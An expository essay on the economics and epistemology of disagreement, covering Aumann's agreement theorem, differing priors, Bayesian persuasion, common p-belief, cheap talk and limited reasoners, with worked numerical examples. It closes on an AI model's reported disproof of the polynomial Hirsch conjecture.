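As the loaded die showed, two people who share all their evidence and update on it correctly can still disagree if they started from different priors. Suppose Amy and Bill have read everything written about a painting. Amy puts the probability that it is genuine at 0.8, Bill puts it at 0.2, and both figures are common knowledge. Aumann's proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when both people's averages are calculated from the same prior, and Amy and Bill have different priors.

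Neither can persuade the other. Amy has no evidence that Bill lacks, so what she says doesn't change his belief, whatever his prior is. Each has also learned the other's prior, but neither treats it as evidence about the painting.

### Adding a test

Suppose a laboratory offers a test that is right 75% of the time, whether the painting is genuine or fake. Amy's odds that the painting is genuine are 4:1, and Bill's are 1:4. A "genuine" result is three times as likely for a genuine painting as for a fake, so it triples both people's odds, while a "fake" result divides them by three.

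| | Amy | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability after a "genuine" result | 12/13, or 0.92 | 3/7, or 0.43 |
| Probability after a "fake" result | 4/7, or 0.57 | 1/13, or 0.08 |
| Chance they give to a "genuine" result | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Bill expects his own probability to average 0.35 × 3/7 + 0.65 × 1/13 = 0.20, his starting value. Amy gives a "genuine" result a higher chance, so she expects Bill's probability to average 0.65 × 3/7 + 0.35 × 1/13, or about 0.31. Bill expects Amy's probability to fall to an average of about 0.69. They agree on how each result would change their probabilities and disagree only about how likely each result is.

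*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021), the published version of their 2019 paper, proves that better evidence makes each person expect the other's view to move even closer to their own. Amy would expect Bill to reach about 0.52 if the test were right 90% of the time, and 0.8 if it were always right.

Both people also expect better evidence to reduce their disagreement on average. Here, either result narrows the gap from 0.60 to 0.49. But a particular result can widen it. If a second, independent test contradicts the first, Amy and Bill return to 0.8 and 0.2.

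These rules always hold when there are two possibilities, such as genuine and fake. When there are more, Kartik and colleagues need the possibilities to be ordered, with higher results pointing towards higher values.

### Choosing evidence for a sceptic or a believer

If a prosecutor and a judge share a prior, and the prosecutor's bonus is proportional to the judge's probability of guilt, the prosecutor cannot expect to gain from any investigation. If their priors differ, the prosecutor can expect to gain. The same is true of a seller and a buyer. Suppose Amy owns the painting and Bill will pay $1,000 times his probability that it is genuine. She expects $200 without the test and about $305 with it, so she would pay up to about $105 to have it done.

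Less obviously, a speaker can also gain when the listener is already more optimistic than she is. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects.

| Benefit | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
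|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Expected benefit | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A pilot study that revealed the exact benefit would hurt the politician, who would expect the bureaucrat's effort to fall to 1.1 on average. Instead, she commissions one that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, he knows the benefit is 1 or 2, considers 2 five times as likely, and raises his effort to 1.83. He gives a benefit other than 1.5 a probability of 0.6, but she gives it 0.9, so she expects his effort to average 1.8.

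The politician thinks the benefit is almost certainly 1, so she expects the pilot to move the bureaucrat's estimate further from the truth. The bureaucrat knows exactly how the pilot works and is happy to learn from it. The rule that each side expects evidence to bring the other closer doesn't apply here, because a result of "not 1.5" supports both the lowest value and the highest.

Alonso and Câmara consider a listener whose action equals the value he expects. They prove that when there are at least three possible values, a speaker who cares about that action can gain from some experiment for almost every pair of priors, even if the speaker's only aim is to make the listener do badly. With two possible values, the politician could not have gained, because any evidence would on average have drawn the bureaucrat's estimate down towards hers.

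The result assumes that the speaker can run any experiment at no cost, and that both people agree on how likely each outcome is given the facts. The second assumption also limits what she can do. Amy's odds are 16 times Bill's before the test, and they are still 16 times his afterwards, because any outcome they both see multiplies both odds by the same number. Anyone who knows the two priors can therefore work out Bill's new probability from Amy's without knowing what the test was. Hellman's *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also disputes the claim that "anything can happen" once people's priors may differ.

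### Learning from someone with a different prior

The fixed ratio also lets people pass on private evidence. Suppose only Amy sees the test result, and she truthfully tells Bill that her probability is now 0.92. Bill knows that she started at 0.8, so he can infer that her odds have tripled. He triples his own odds, which raises his probability to 0.43. They still disagree, even though Bill has now taken full account of Amy's evidence.

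If Bill doesn't know Amy's prior, it is much harder for him to infer her evidence from her stated probability. Someone at 0.92 may have started at 0.8 and seen a "genuine" result, or started at 0.97 and seen a "fake" one. In *Public Disagreement*, Sethi and Yildiz (2012) study groups whose members cannot observe each other's priors. If the priors are independent, some private information is never revealed. In a large group almost none is, and people end up about as far apart as if they had received no information. If each person's prior is correlated with at least one other person's, then with rare exceptions the group eventually pools everything its members know. They may still disagree, but only because their priors differ.

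### Should rational people share a prior?

If Amy and Bill have had the same information all their lives but hold different priors, at least one of them is being unreasonable, according to Harsanyi's argument for a common prior (often called the Harsanyi doctrine).

Aumann thought open disagreement between people who respect each other may not refute this doctrine, because they may still suspect each other of systematic biases like those Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. People may also disregard information they find unpleasant, as Tversky had suggested to him. Aumann thought much of the work on reconciling experts' opinions took the doctrine for granted. It makes sense for experts to adjust to each other's estimates if each estimate carries information, but not if the experts simply have "innate" differences in their priors.

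Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people have their own tastes but not their own probabilities. Savage's theory derives both from a single person's choices and does not require two people's probabilities to match. Morris also argued that the common prior assumption would prevent people from ever disagreeing in public, yet apparently rational people often do.

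Lederman replies that this second argument needs more than a common prior, because people who share a prior can still openly disagree if they lack common knowledge of what that prior is, as Evens and Odds do. Lederman wants to protect the *uniqueness thesis*, that a given body of evidence supports only one fully rational opinion. Scientists who have argued for decades, or jurors at the end of a long trial, seem to be counterexamples, because they know each other's views and still disagree without seeming irrational. If Lederman is right, they could still have a common prior. His reply removes an objection to common priors, but it doesn't show that rational people must have them.

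A different objection concerns what the prior represents. Aumann argued in 1987 that anyone who accepts the Bayesian view must expect players of a game to be in equilibrium, and his argument assumed a common prior. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, considers two readings of the model behind this argument. On the first, the model describes only what the players believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. There was no earlier stage at which they held a prior, so it is meaningless to say that they shared one. On the second, there was such a stage, but Gul considers that picture "distinctively non-Bayesian". Aumann replied the same year by restating Harsanyi's doctrine, but the dispute continues. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistencies of Beliefs*, call the earlier stage "not only meaningless but nonsensical" and reinterpret a common prior as a kind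 of consistency among people's present beliefs.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, defends common priors by asking where priors come from. If you were convinced that fleas sing, and then learned that you believed it only because an experimenter had altered your brain, it would seem irrational to stay convinced. Hanson therefore gives each person a *pre-prior*, which assigns probabilities both to the facts and to the ways people might have come to have their priors. He requires each person's prior to equal their pre-prior updated on who received which prior.

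Suppose a fair coin had decided whether Amy got the prior of 0.8 and Bill the prior of 0.2, or the other way round. Under Hanson's condition, Amy's pre-prior must give the painting a 0.8 chance of being genuine if she got the high prior, and 0.2 if she got the low one. She must therefore think she had a 0.8 chance of getting the high prior if the painting is genuine, and a 0.2 chance if it is a fake. Bill must think the same about himself. So each must believe that the coin was likely to give them the more accurate prior and the other person the less accurate one.

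Nobody believes that about a coin, and Hanson argues that we should not believe it about genes either. If there were a gene for optimism, then under Mendel's rules a sibling with more reason to be optimistic would be no more likely to inherit it. Amy and Bill must therefore either share a prior or disagree about how they came by their priors. The weak point of the argument is the pre-prior. Hanson admits that it describes counterfactual beliefs, since nobody has ever been in a position to hold one, and someone who finds Gul's earlier stage meaningless is unlikely to accept a stage before that.

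Even so, Hanson's argument makes it harder to excuse a disagreement by citing a different prior. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson suggest that people disagree partly because their priors include the belief that they reason better than others. People criticise this attitude in everyone else, and Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest.

### A betting test

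We can give the common prior a meaning without supposing that anyone ever held it. Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, credit this idea to several economists, including Morris (1994), Samet (1998) and Feinberg (2000). In a finite model, people's present beliefs could have come from a common prior exactly when there is no bet that they commonly know to favour all of them. A bet here is any list of payments, one for each state, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

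For Amy and Bill, such a bet is easy to find. If they bet a dollar at even odds on whether the painting is genuine, each expects to win 60 cents. The test can also reveal differences that Aumann's theorem would not reveal. Suppose someone tosses two coins, and agent 1 sees only the first and agent 2 only the second. Agent 2 always thinks the coin she can't see is equally likely to be heads or tails. Agent 1 thinks the same after seeing tails, but after seeing heads he thinks the other coin is twice as likely to be heads as tails.

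These two agents have no common prior, even though they don't have common knowledge of differing probabilities for any event. To fit agent 2's probabilities, a common prior must make heads–heads as likely as tails–heads, and heads–tails as likely as tails–tails. To fit agent 1's probabilities after tails, it must also make tails–heads as likely as tails–tails. All four results must then be equally likely, but agent 1's probabilities after heads require heads–heads to be twice as likely as heads–tails. The following bet exploits this.

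| First coin | Second coin | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Agent 2 pays agent 1 $4 |
| Heads | Tails | Agent 1 pays agent 2 $7 |
| Tails | Heads | Agent 1 pays agent 2 $5 |
| Tails | Tails | Agent 2 pays agent 1 $6 |

After seeing heads, agent 1 expects to gain 2/3 × $4 − 1/3 × $7, or about 33 cents. After seeing tails, he expects to gain 50 cents. Agent 2 expects to gain 50 cents whichever side she sees. Both therefore want to take the bet in every state, and this is common knowledge.

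A geometric argument shows why such a bet must exist. One set contains all the priors that would lead to agent 1's present opinions, and another contains all those that would lead to agent 2's. Both sets are convex, meaning that any mixture of two priors in a set is also in it. If the sets overlap, any prior in the overlap is a common prior. If they don't, a flat surface can separate them. That surface corresponds to a list of payments whose average is positive under every prior in agent 1's set and negative under every prior in agent 2's. Each set includes, for each of the agent's cells, a prior that puts all its weight on that cell, so both agents expect to gain from the bet whatever they have learned.

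In infinite models, the equivalence can fail without further conditions. Even in finite models, an observer applying the test must know what each person would believe in every state, including states that everyone knows are not the true one. Watching whether people bet is a poor substitute, because people in experiments often accept bets they should refuse, even when they share a common prior.

### What a conversation can reveal

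Di Tillio and colleagues offer a test for a common prior that uses only a record of what two people said. At each stage, both people state their probability for an event at the same time and then update. Any finite record is consistent with a common prior, so the test applies only to a conversation that goes on forever.

The idea is that two people with a common prior are, in a sense, one person with different information. Someone who listened to the first speaker at some stages and the second at others should therefore hear a sequence of opinions that a single learner could have produced. A single learner's opinion cannot keep swinging forever. To move from 40% to 50%, for instance, a Bayesian must receive news that had at most an 80% chance of arriving. If the swings have an infinite total, these chances multiply to zero.

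Suppose the first speaker says 50%, 50%, 42%, 42%, 38% and so on, while the second says 10%, 17%, 17%, 22%, 22% and so on. Both sequences approach about 31%, and each is reasonable for one person. From the second stage on, the gaps between them are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. A listener who switched between the speakers at every stage would hear 50%, 17%, 42%, 22%, 38%, which swings too much for a single learner. The two speakers therefore do not have a common prior, except in a case with probability zero. If each gap had been half the one before, the sum would have been finite and the conversation would have passed this test for a common prior.

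Two people with a common prior must reach agreement fast enough that the gaps between their probabilities add up to a finite total. This is the only requirement as long as both stay clear of 0 and 1 and each person's sequence of probabilities is one that a single learner could produce. Passing this test proves little, because people with different priors could have had the same conversation. The test also can never show that a real pair lacks a common prior, because that would take an infinite conversation.

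### When shared evidence removes the difference

If Amy and Bill can keep testing the painting, their priors soon matter very little. Suppose it is genuine, and each new test is independent and right 75% of the time. After 12 tests, "genuine" results should outnumber "fake" ones by about six. A lead of six multiplies both people's odds by 3⁶, or 729, which puts Bill at 99.5% and Amy at 99.97%. Her odds are still 16 times his, but their probabilities now differ by only about half a percentage point.

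David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962, known as the *merging of opinions*. As two people observe more and more of the same data, their forecasts of what they will see next converge, provided neither has ruled out anything that the other considers possible. The condition is needed because if Bill had started by giving the painting no chance of being genuine, multiplying his odds by 729 would have left them at zero. Alonso and Câmara avoid this problem by assuming that both people give every possibility some probability.

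The theorem is about forecasts of the data, and people can agree on those while disagreeing about what the data mean. Suppose Amy and Bill don't know how accurate the test is. They run it thousands of times, and 75% of the results are "genuine". They would see this if the painting were genuine and the test were right 75% of the time, but also if the painting were a fake and the test were right only 25% of the time, perhaps because the forger used old canvas and pigments that usually produce a "genuine" result.

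Suppose that, before the tests, Amy thought an accuracy of 75% was nine times as likely as 25%, and Bill thought the two were equally likely. The results multiply Amy's odds by nine, taking her to 97%, and leave Bill at 20%. Both now expect 75% of future results to be "genuine", as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, so further tests will not bring them closer. If they had both started at 50%, the same results would have made them disagree, with Amy at 90% and Bill still at 50%.

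Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed that this problem can arise even when two people are each almost certain how signals relate to the facts. They can still disagree widely after seeing an infinite amount of the same data. When the results don't quite match what either expected, each person's conclusion depends on how they explain the mismatch, and they may explain it differently.

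## What changes when agents are unsure of each other's knowledge, rationality or honesty?

Two people who share a prior can still disagree if they aren't quite sure what the other thinks, if one of them misreads the evidence, or if one of them might be lying. These problems affect agreement and persuasion differently.

### Almost knowing each other's opinions

People are rarely certain of what others think, so in 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced knowing a claim with giving it a high probability. An event is *evident p-belief* if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. A claim is *common p-belief* if such an event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone gives the claim a probability of at least p. If p is 1 and every state has a positive probability, common p-belief is the same as common knowledge.

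Suppose someone draws one of 21 numbered tickets at random. Agent 1 learns only whether it is ticket 21, and agent 2 learns only whether it is ticket 1. Each then estimates the probability that the ticket is not number 21. If the ticket is number 7, agent 1 is certain that it is not 21, and agent 2 gives this a probability of 19/20, or 95%. Agent 1 is 95% sure of agent 2's opinion, because there is a 5% chance, given what agent 1 knows, that the ticket is number 1 and agent 2 is also certain. Agent 2 is likewise 95% sure of agent 1's opinion. Whenever the ticket is between 2 and 20, both agents are 95% sure that it is in this range, so their two opinions are common 0.95-belief.

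Monderer and Samet proved that if people have a common prior and their opinions are common p-belief, those opinions differ by at most 2(1 − p). When p is 0.95, that is 10 percentage points. *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman, 1996) halved the bound to 1 − p, or 5 points. In the ticket example, a version of Neeman's, the opinions differ by exactly 5 points, so no smaller bound holds in general.

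The proof adapts Aumann's averaging argument. Given an evident 0.95-belief event, let S₁ be the set of states in which agent 1 is at least 95% sure of it, and define S₂ in the same way for agent 2. Each set consists of whole cells of that agent's partition, so agent 1's opinion equals the probability of E given S₁, and agent 2's equals the probability of E given S₂. The overlap of the two sets makes up at least 95% of each, whereas under common knowledge the sets would be the same. If E has probability x in the overlap, each opinion must lie between 0.95x and 0.95x + 0.05, so the two opinions differ by at most 0.05.

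*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* measures the uncertainty with two numbers, δ and ε, defined for some event B. δ measures how far B is from an event that each agent can recognise exactly, and ε is the share of B in which the claim is false. If a pair of opinions is (δ, ε)-common knowledge and 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, the opinions differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ). In the ticket example, B is "2 to 20". The closest event that agent 1 can recognise is "1 to 20", which adds one ticket to B's 19, so δ is 1/19. The opinions are the same throughout B, so ε is 0. The bound is 10 points, twice the actual gap.

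This version has a looser bound but also covers continuous quantities, where any exact opinion may have probability zero and people can only know each other's opinions to within a range. If the ranges are common knowledge, they must overlap, because the direction of a disagreement can't be common knowledge.

Versions of Neeman's bound can hold even when beliefs aren't probabilities. Pacuit and Yang use *plausibility measures*, which may rank some events as more plausible than others and leave other pairs unranked. They proved the bound for measures whose values add up as probabilities do, given either of two further sets of conditions. One set requires the values to multiply like conditional probabilities. The other doesn't, but it requires, among other things, that the reliability of any two agents' beliefs always be comparable. Both versions keep the property of averages that Aumann's proof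 relies on: if an event's plausibility lies between two limits in each of several separate cases, it lies between them for all those cases together. In models of belief that lack the necessary properties, the bound typically fails or becomes trivial.

### A long chain of knowledge

Common p-belief allows some doubt at every level of agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs. A finite chain of "I know that you know" allows no doubt up to a certain level but requires nothing beyond it, and agents can still disagree widely even when the chain is very long.

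Suppose Cara emails Dan. Their computers automatically answer every message that arrives, but each message has a 1/2 chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each person sees only how many messages their own computer sent. Cara knows that either her last message got lost, which had a 1/2 chance, or it arrived and Dan's reply got lost, which had a 1/4 chance. She therefore assigns probability 2/3 to the lost message being hers. If Dan has received at least one message, he reasons the same way about his own last message, so he assigns only 1/3 to the lost message being Cara's.

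If the computers sent 102 messages in all, Cara and Dan each know the other's opinion, each know that the other knows, and so on for 100 steps, yet they still disagree by 33 points. This chain of knowledge goes back to the first message. If that message had been lost, Dan would have received nothing and would have been certain that the lost message was Cara's. Their opinions are common p-belief only for p up to 1/3.

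Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, uses partitions like these to show that an event can be almost certain without ever being common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. But he notes that the bound on disagreement needs only *weak common p-belief*, meaning that the opinions would be common p-belief if people ignored some of what they know. So if two people were at least 95% likely beforehand to hold a particular pair of opinions, those opinions can differ by at most 10 points, however little either knows about the other. Neeman's argument reduces this limit to 5 points.

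The emails fit this pattern. If each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, Cara and Dan are 99% likely to end up with conflicting opinions, but those opinions are about 50.3% and 49.7%. The first version allowed a large disagreement because Dan had a 50% chance of receiving nothing.

Morris gives a similar result for trade. Suppose an asset is worth between $0 and $100, and it is weak common 0.95-belief that the buyer and seller are both willing to trade. The buyer's estimate of its value can then exceed the seller's by at most $10. If trading costs more than $10, they will not trade, even if each thinks there is a small chance the other is irrational.

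Even a small suspicion that the speaker knows something can change the listener's belief a lot, although it moved the listener by only a few percentage points in the earlier example of a speaker who might have peeked at a die. Suppose the listener knows that the die shows 4 or 6, and is 95% sure that the speaker has not seen it. A speaker who hasn't seen the die would say "I saw a six" 1% of the time, whatever the roll, while one who has seen it would say so whenever it was true, and only then. The listener would therefore hear the claim with probability 0.0595 after a 6 and 0.0095 after a 4. Hearing it raises the listener's belief in a 6 from 50% to 86%, even if the speaker is making it up.

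So a listener who is 95% sure that the speaker has nothing to add can still move by more than 5 points after a single message. But across all the messages the speaker might send, this listener expects to move by no more than 2.5 points on average.

### Overlooking the absence of a signal

An exact Bayesian learns from the absence of a signal as well as from its presence. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, first circulated in 1989, studies people who can fail to notice when a signal is absent. In one of his examples, the ozone layer is equally likely to be intact or disintegrating, and disintegration would produce gamma rays. If scientists detect gamma rays, they look for the cause and find it, but if there are none, nobody notices their absence.

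| Ozone layer | Gamma rays | States the scientists consider possible | Their probability of disintegration | An exact Bayesian's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disintegrating | Yes | Disintegrating | 1 | 1 |
| Intact | No | Disintegrating or intact | 1/2 | 0 |

The two sets of possible states overlap, so they don't form a partition. The scientists' probability also drifts predictably, from 1/2 at the start to an average of 3/4 afterwards.

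Geanakoplos points out that people who make such errors act like exact Bayesians with the wrong prior. The scientists act as if they had started with a 2/3 probability of disintegration and believed that disintegration produces gamma rays only half the time. Someone who actually held those beliefs would already have accounted for the absence of gamma rays, so mentioning it would have no effect. But a colleague with the same instrument readings can move these scientists from 1/2 to 0 by saying, "There are no gamma rays." A colleague who wants them to stay worried can keep quiet. One lapse in exact updating is therefore enough to allow persuasion between people with the same evidence.

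Agreement is less fragile. Geanakoplos worked out how badly people can process information before they start to disagree openly or bet against each other. He describes each person by the set of states they consider possible in each state, and uses five conditions:

- *Nondeluded*: the person never rules out the true state.
- *Knowing that you know*: if the person knows something, they would also know it in every state they consider possible.
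- *Nested*: any two of the person's sets either have no state in common or lie one inside the other. This fits someone who remembers more reports on some occasions than on others, but always in the same order.
- *Balanced*: take any event that cannot happen without the person knowing it. There is a way to give each of the person's sets a weight so that the weights covering each state add up to 1 inside the event and 0 outside it. Weights can be negative.
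- *Positively balanced*: the same, but without negative weights.

| If everyone is | Then this cannot happen |
|---|---|
| Nondeluded and balanced | They have common knowledge that their probabilities differ, and of what those probabilities are |
| Nondeluded and positively balanced | They bet against each other, and this is common knowledge |
| Nondeluded and nested, and knows what they know | They bet against each other in equilibrium, whether or not it is common knowledge |

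The conditions get stricter further down the table, and agents with partitions meet all of them. Being nondeluded is not enough for any of the three results. Aumann's proof has a step that adds up an agent's cells, which cover each state exactly once because they form a partition. Balanced sets do the same after weighting, so balance can replace that step.

The ozone scientists also meet every condition, so nobody can get them to accept a losing bet in equilibrium. Suppose a bet pays them $1 if the ozone layer is disintegrating and costs them $2 if it is intact. They would accept only after detecting gamma rays, when they are sure to win, so nobody would offer it.

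The same habit does more harm when there are two signals. In an example adapted from Geanakoplos, the pressure in a boiler is too low, right or too high, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. One light comes on unless the pressure is too high, and another comes on unless it is too low. Watson notices lights that are on but learns nothing from a light that is off. When the pressure is too low, he sees only the first light, concludes that the pressure is too low or right, and gives "right" a probability of 3/5. When the pressure is too high, he sees only the second light and again gives "right" a probability of 3/5. When the pressure is right, he sees both lights and is certain that it is right.

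Watson will therefore always accept an even-money bet of $1 that the pressure is right. He loses an average of 14 cents, because the pressure is right only three times in seven. Someone who knows nothing about the boiler will take the other side, and it is common knowledge that both accept. Watson is balanced, but only with a weight of −1 on the set containing only "right". So he will knowingly bet against people, but he and another person can't have common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to an event.

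A person can also meet the second set of conditions and fail the third. Suppose states a, b and c are equally likely, and a bet costs Watson $2 in a or b and pays him $3 in c. In b he rules out a, so he expects to gain 50 cents and accepts. In a and c he rules out nothing, expects to lose, and refuses. He therefore bets only in b, where he always loses. In b he still considers c possible, even though in c he would not have been able to rule out a. He could have worked out that he was in b by asking himself why he was willing to bet. The other side offers the bet every time without knowing whether he will accept, so the bet is not common knowledge.

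The first row of the table needs a correction. *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* gives a counterexample with five equally likely states. Agent 2 learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. Agent 1 considers {1, 2} possible in states 1 and 2, {2, 3} in state 3, {4, 5} in state 4, and all five states in state 5. In states 1, 2 and 3, it is common knowledge that agent 1 gives the event {1, 3} probability 1/2 and agent 2 gives it 2/3. Agent 1 is nondeluded and counts as balanced, but only because the definition allows weights that subtract {4, 5} from the set of all five states, even though agent 1 never has either set as information in states 1 to 3.

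The paper restores the result with *local balancedness*, which allows only the sets that the person could have within the event. The second row doesn't have this problem because, without negative weights to cancel it out, any set that extends outside the event must have a weight of zero.

### Listening to someone who may be lying

Aumann's theorem applies only if each person knows the other's real opinion, which is harder to learn from someone who may be lying.

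In the earlier dialogue about a fair die, agent 1 knows that the roll is even and agent 2 knows that it is high. Suppose the die shows a 6, but agent 2 thinks there is a 1/2 chance that agent 1 is a liar who would say "one third" even after an odd roll, when the honest answer is "zero". When agent 2 hears "one third", 4 and 6 are each twice as likely as 5, so agent 2 gives a six a probability of 2/5. That probability would have been 1/2 with complete trust and would have stayed at 1/3 with none.

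Agent 2 honestly answers "two fifths". Agent 1 infers that the roll is high and says "one half". A liar would say that too, so agent 2 stays at two fifths. They keep disagreeing even though they share a prior and both update exactly. This is consistent with Aumann's theorem because agent 2 doesn't know agent 1's real opinion.

The liar in this example follows a fixed rule. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed *cheap talk*, in which a speaker with private information instead strategically chooses what to say. Talking is free, nobody can check the claims, and the listener knows the speaker's motives.

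Suppose a manager knows what a project will cost, and the finance director knows only that the cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. The director wants the budget to match the cost, while the manager wants it to be $5,000 higher, a bias of 1/20 of the range. Each person's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual budget and the one they want.

The manager can't simply report the cost. If the director believed exact figures, the manager would add $5,000. If the director then subtracted $5,000 from every figure, the manager would add $10,000. Only vaguer messages can be credible, and at most three of them are distinguishable:

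| Message | Actual cost | Budget the director sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | $0 to $13,300 | $6,700 |
| "Medium" | $13,300 to $46,700 | $30,000 |
| "High" | $46,700 to $100,000 | $73,300 |

If the cost is on the border between "low" and "medium", the manager would like a budget of about $18,300. That is halfway between the budgets the two messages lead to, so the manager has no reason to prefer either message. For the same to be true at every border, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or $20,000 here. Four ranges would have to be at least $0, $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000 wide, which is more than the $100,000 available. If the bias is $25,000 or more, even two ranges don't fit. The director then learns nothing from the manager and sets a budget of $50,000.

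Even with the smaller bias, the director's estimate can be far from the cost the manager knows. If the cost is $50,000, the manager says "high" and the director expects $73,300. The manager wanted $55,000, but "medium" would have led to $30,000, which is even further off. Both would be better off if the manager could prove the cost.

Now suppose the director has read the same quotes as the manager and knows just as much about the cost. By the same cancelling argument, no message from the manager will change the director's estimate, whether or not the director trusts the manager. Distrust can reduce a message's effect only when the sender knows more than the listener.

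The message may still change the director's opinion of the manager. If the quotes they have both read point to about $40,000 and the manager says $90,000, the director learns something about the manager's honesty. The director will give less weight to the next claim the manager makes that the director can't check.

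## Can an argument persuade someone who has the evidence but has not worked out what follows?

A teacher asks Ella and Finn whether 8,633 is a prime number. Ella isn't sure. Finn says "89 times 97", Ella does the multiplication, and she becomes certain that the number isn't prime. She already knew what a prime is and how to multiply, so Finn has given her no new evidence.

The partition model cannot describe this conversation. In the model, Ella is logically omniscient and 89 × 97 is 8,633 in every state, so she already knows that the number isn't prime. Finn's remark excludes no states, so it cannot change any of her probabilities.

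### Calculations as private information

The main repair is to treat the result of a calculation as something a person observes, like the result of a coin toss. The list of states must then include some in which 8,633 is prime. Those states are impossible, but Ella hasn't ruled them out yet, so she can give them a probability.

Between 8,000 and 9,000 there are 110 primes, so a number in that range has an 11% chance of being prime. Ella can see from the digits of 8,633 that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to about 41%. Suppose she then tries the remaining primes up to 37 and finds no divisor. Only 145 numbers in the range pass all these tests, and 110 of them are prime, so she now puts the chance at 76%.

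Finn, meanwhile, has looked at the digits and tried the twelve primes from 41 to 89. Larger primes don't need testing, because a number of this size that isn't prime must have a prime factor below 93. If Ella knows which divisions Finn tried and trusts him, he can take her from 76% to 0 by saying "It isn't prime", without giving the factors. If he had found no divisor, he would have said "about one half", and she would have become certain that the number was prime. This is a Bayesian dialogue about divisions instead of dice, and Finn persuades Ella because he has a result that she lacks.

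If Finn had tried the same divisions as Ella, and both knew this, they would both say 76% and have nothing to tell each other. So people with the same evidence can still persuade each other unless they have also done the same calculations.

The repaired model still makes strong assumptions about Ella. She has to know how often numbers that pass her tests turn out to be prime, and update exactly on that. She also has to see some implications immediately, since accepting that 89 × 97 is 8,633 means ruling out every state in which 8,633 is prime. And the order in which she hears two results can't matter to her, so someone who always sides with the last argument they heard doesn't fit the repaired model any better than the original one.

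### Disagreements about error

Hanson, in *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, complained that most general models of limited reasoners let them calculate nearly as much as an ideal Bayesian. Some assume that agents know anything a Turing machine could work out in finite time. Hanson's own agents, called "Bayesian wannabes", have a common prior and want to be exact Bayesians, but each one's estimate is the exact Bayesian estimate plus an error. The error can be of any size and can depend on what the agent has learned.

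Hanson published the resulting theorem in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003). Suppose two wannabes agree that their estimates meet certain consistency conditions that are easy to compute. They can then knowingly disagree about a quantity only if they also knowingly disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

The simplest case follows from Aumann's averaging argument. Within P, the smallest event that is common knowledge, the two exact Bayesian estimates have the same average, so any gap between the averages of the actual estimates must come from errors. If it is common knowledge that one agent's estimate is at least ten points higher, their average errors must differ by at least ten points. An agent who believes that their own errors average zero must then believe that the other's do not. If both believe this about themselves, they disagree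 about whose errors cause the gap.

In Lederman's example, Evens always gives an even roll a probability of 1/2, and Odds, who learns only whether the roll is low or high, always gives it 1/3. The example can serve as a test here if Odds instead has the same prior as Evens and says 1/3 after a high roll because he miscounts.

| Roll | Evens's estimate | Exact estimate for Odds | Odds's actual estimate | Odds's error |
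|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

Both estimates are common knowledge, and they differ by 1/6, the size of Odds's average error. That average is the same whatever the die shows, so neither agent's private information about the roll is relevant to it. If the die shows a 1, Odds makes no error on that roll, but he and Evens still disagree about his average error.

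If Odds accepted that his errors average −1/6, he could add 1/6 to all his estimates. He would then always say 1/2, and the disagreement would end, although each of his estimates would still be wrong. Evens would do better to point out that two of the three high numbers are even. She can say this without knowing what he has seen, and it gives him no new information about the roll. But if the roll is high, it changes his estimate from 1/3 to 2/3.

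Hanson concludes that disagreements are not fundamentally about information, which goes slightly further than the theorem. The theorem shows only that a disagreement about error must accompany the original disagreement, which private information may still have started. People may not be able to settle the disagreement about error either, since Hanson concedes that the average error would be extremely difficult to compute exactly. The theorem also doesn't cover people who admit that their errors lean one way but fail to correct for it.

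### Arguments the listener can check

Ella might have needed up to 24 divisions to find a factor of 8,633, but she can check Finn's answer, 89 times 97, with one multiplication. If the product is correct, she knows that 8,633 is not prime, whether or not Finn is honest and whatever else he has kept to himself, because a prime is never the product of two smaller whole numbers.

Mathematicians had a much larger experience of this kind with the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The *diameter* of a polytope is the number of edges needed to walk between its two most distant corners. According to the conjecture, the diameter is at most some polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of sides. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an open collaboration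 that tried to settle the conjecture in 2010. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof that one of its AI models had found.

Sophie Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that before the conjecture was solved, researchers in the field disagreed about it and most would not have bet either way. Settling it took no new observations about the world, because the definitions they had used for decades already implied the answer. An exact Bayesian would have known it from the start.

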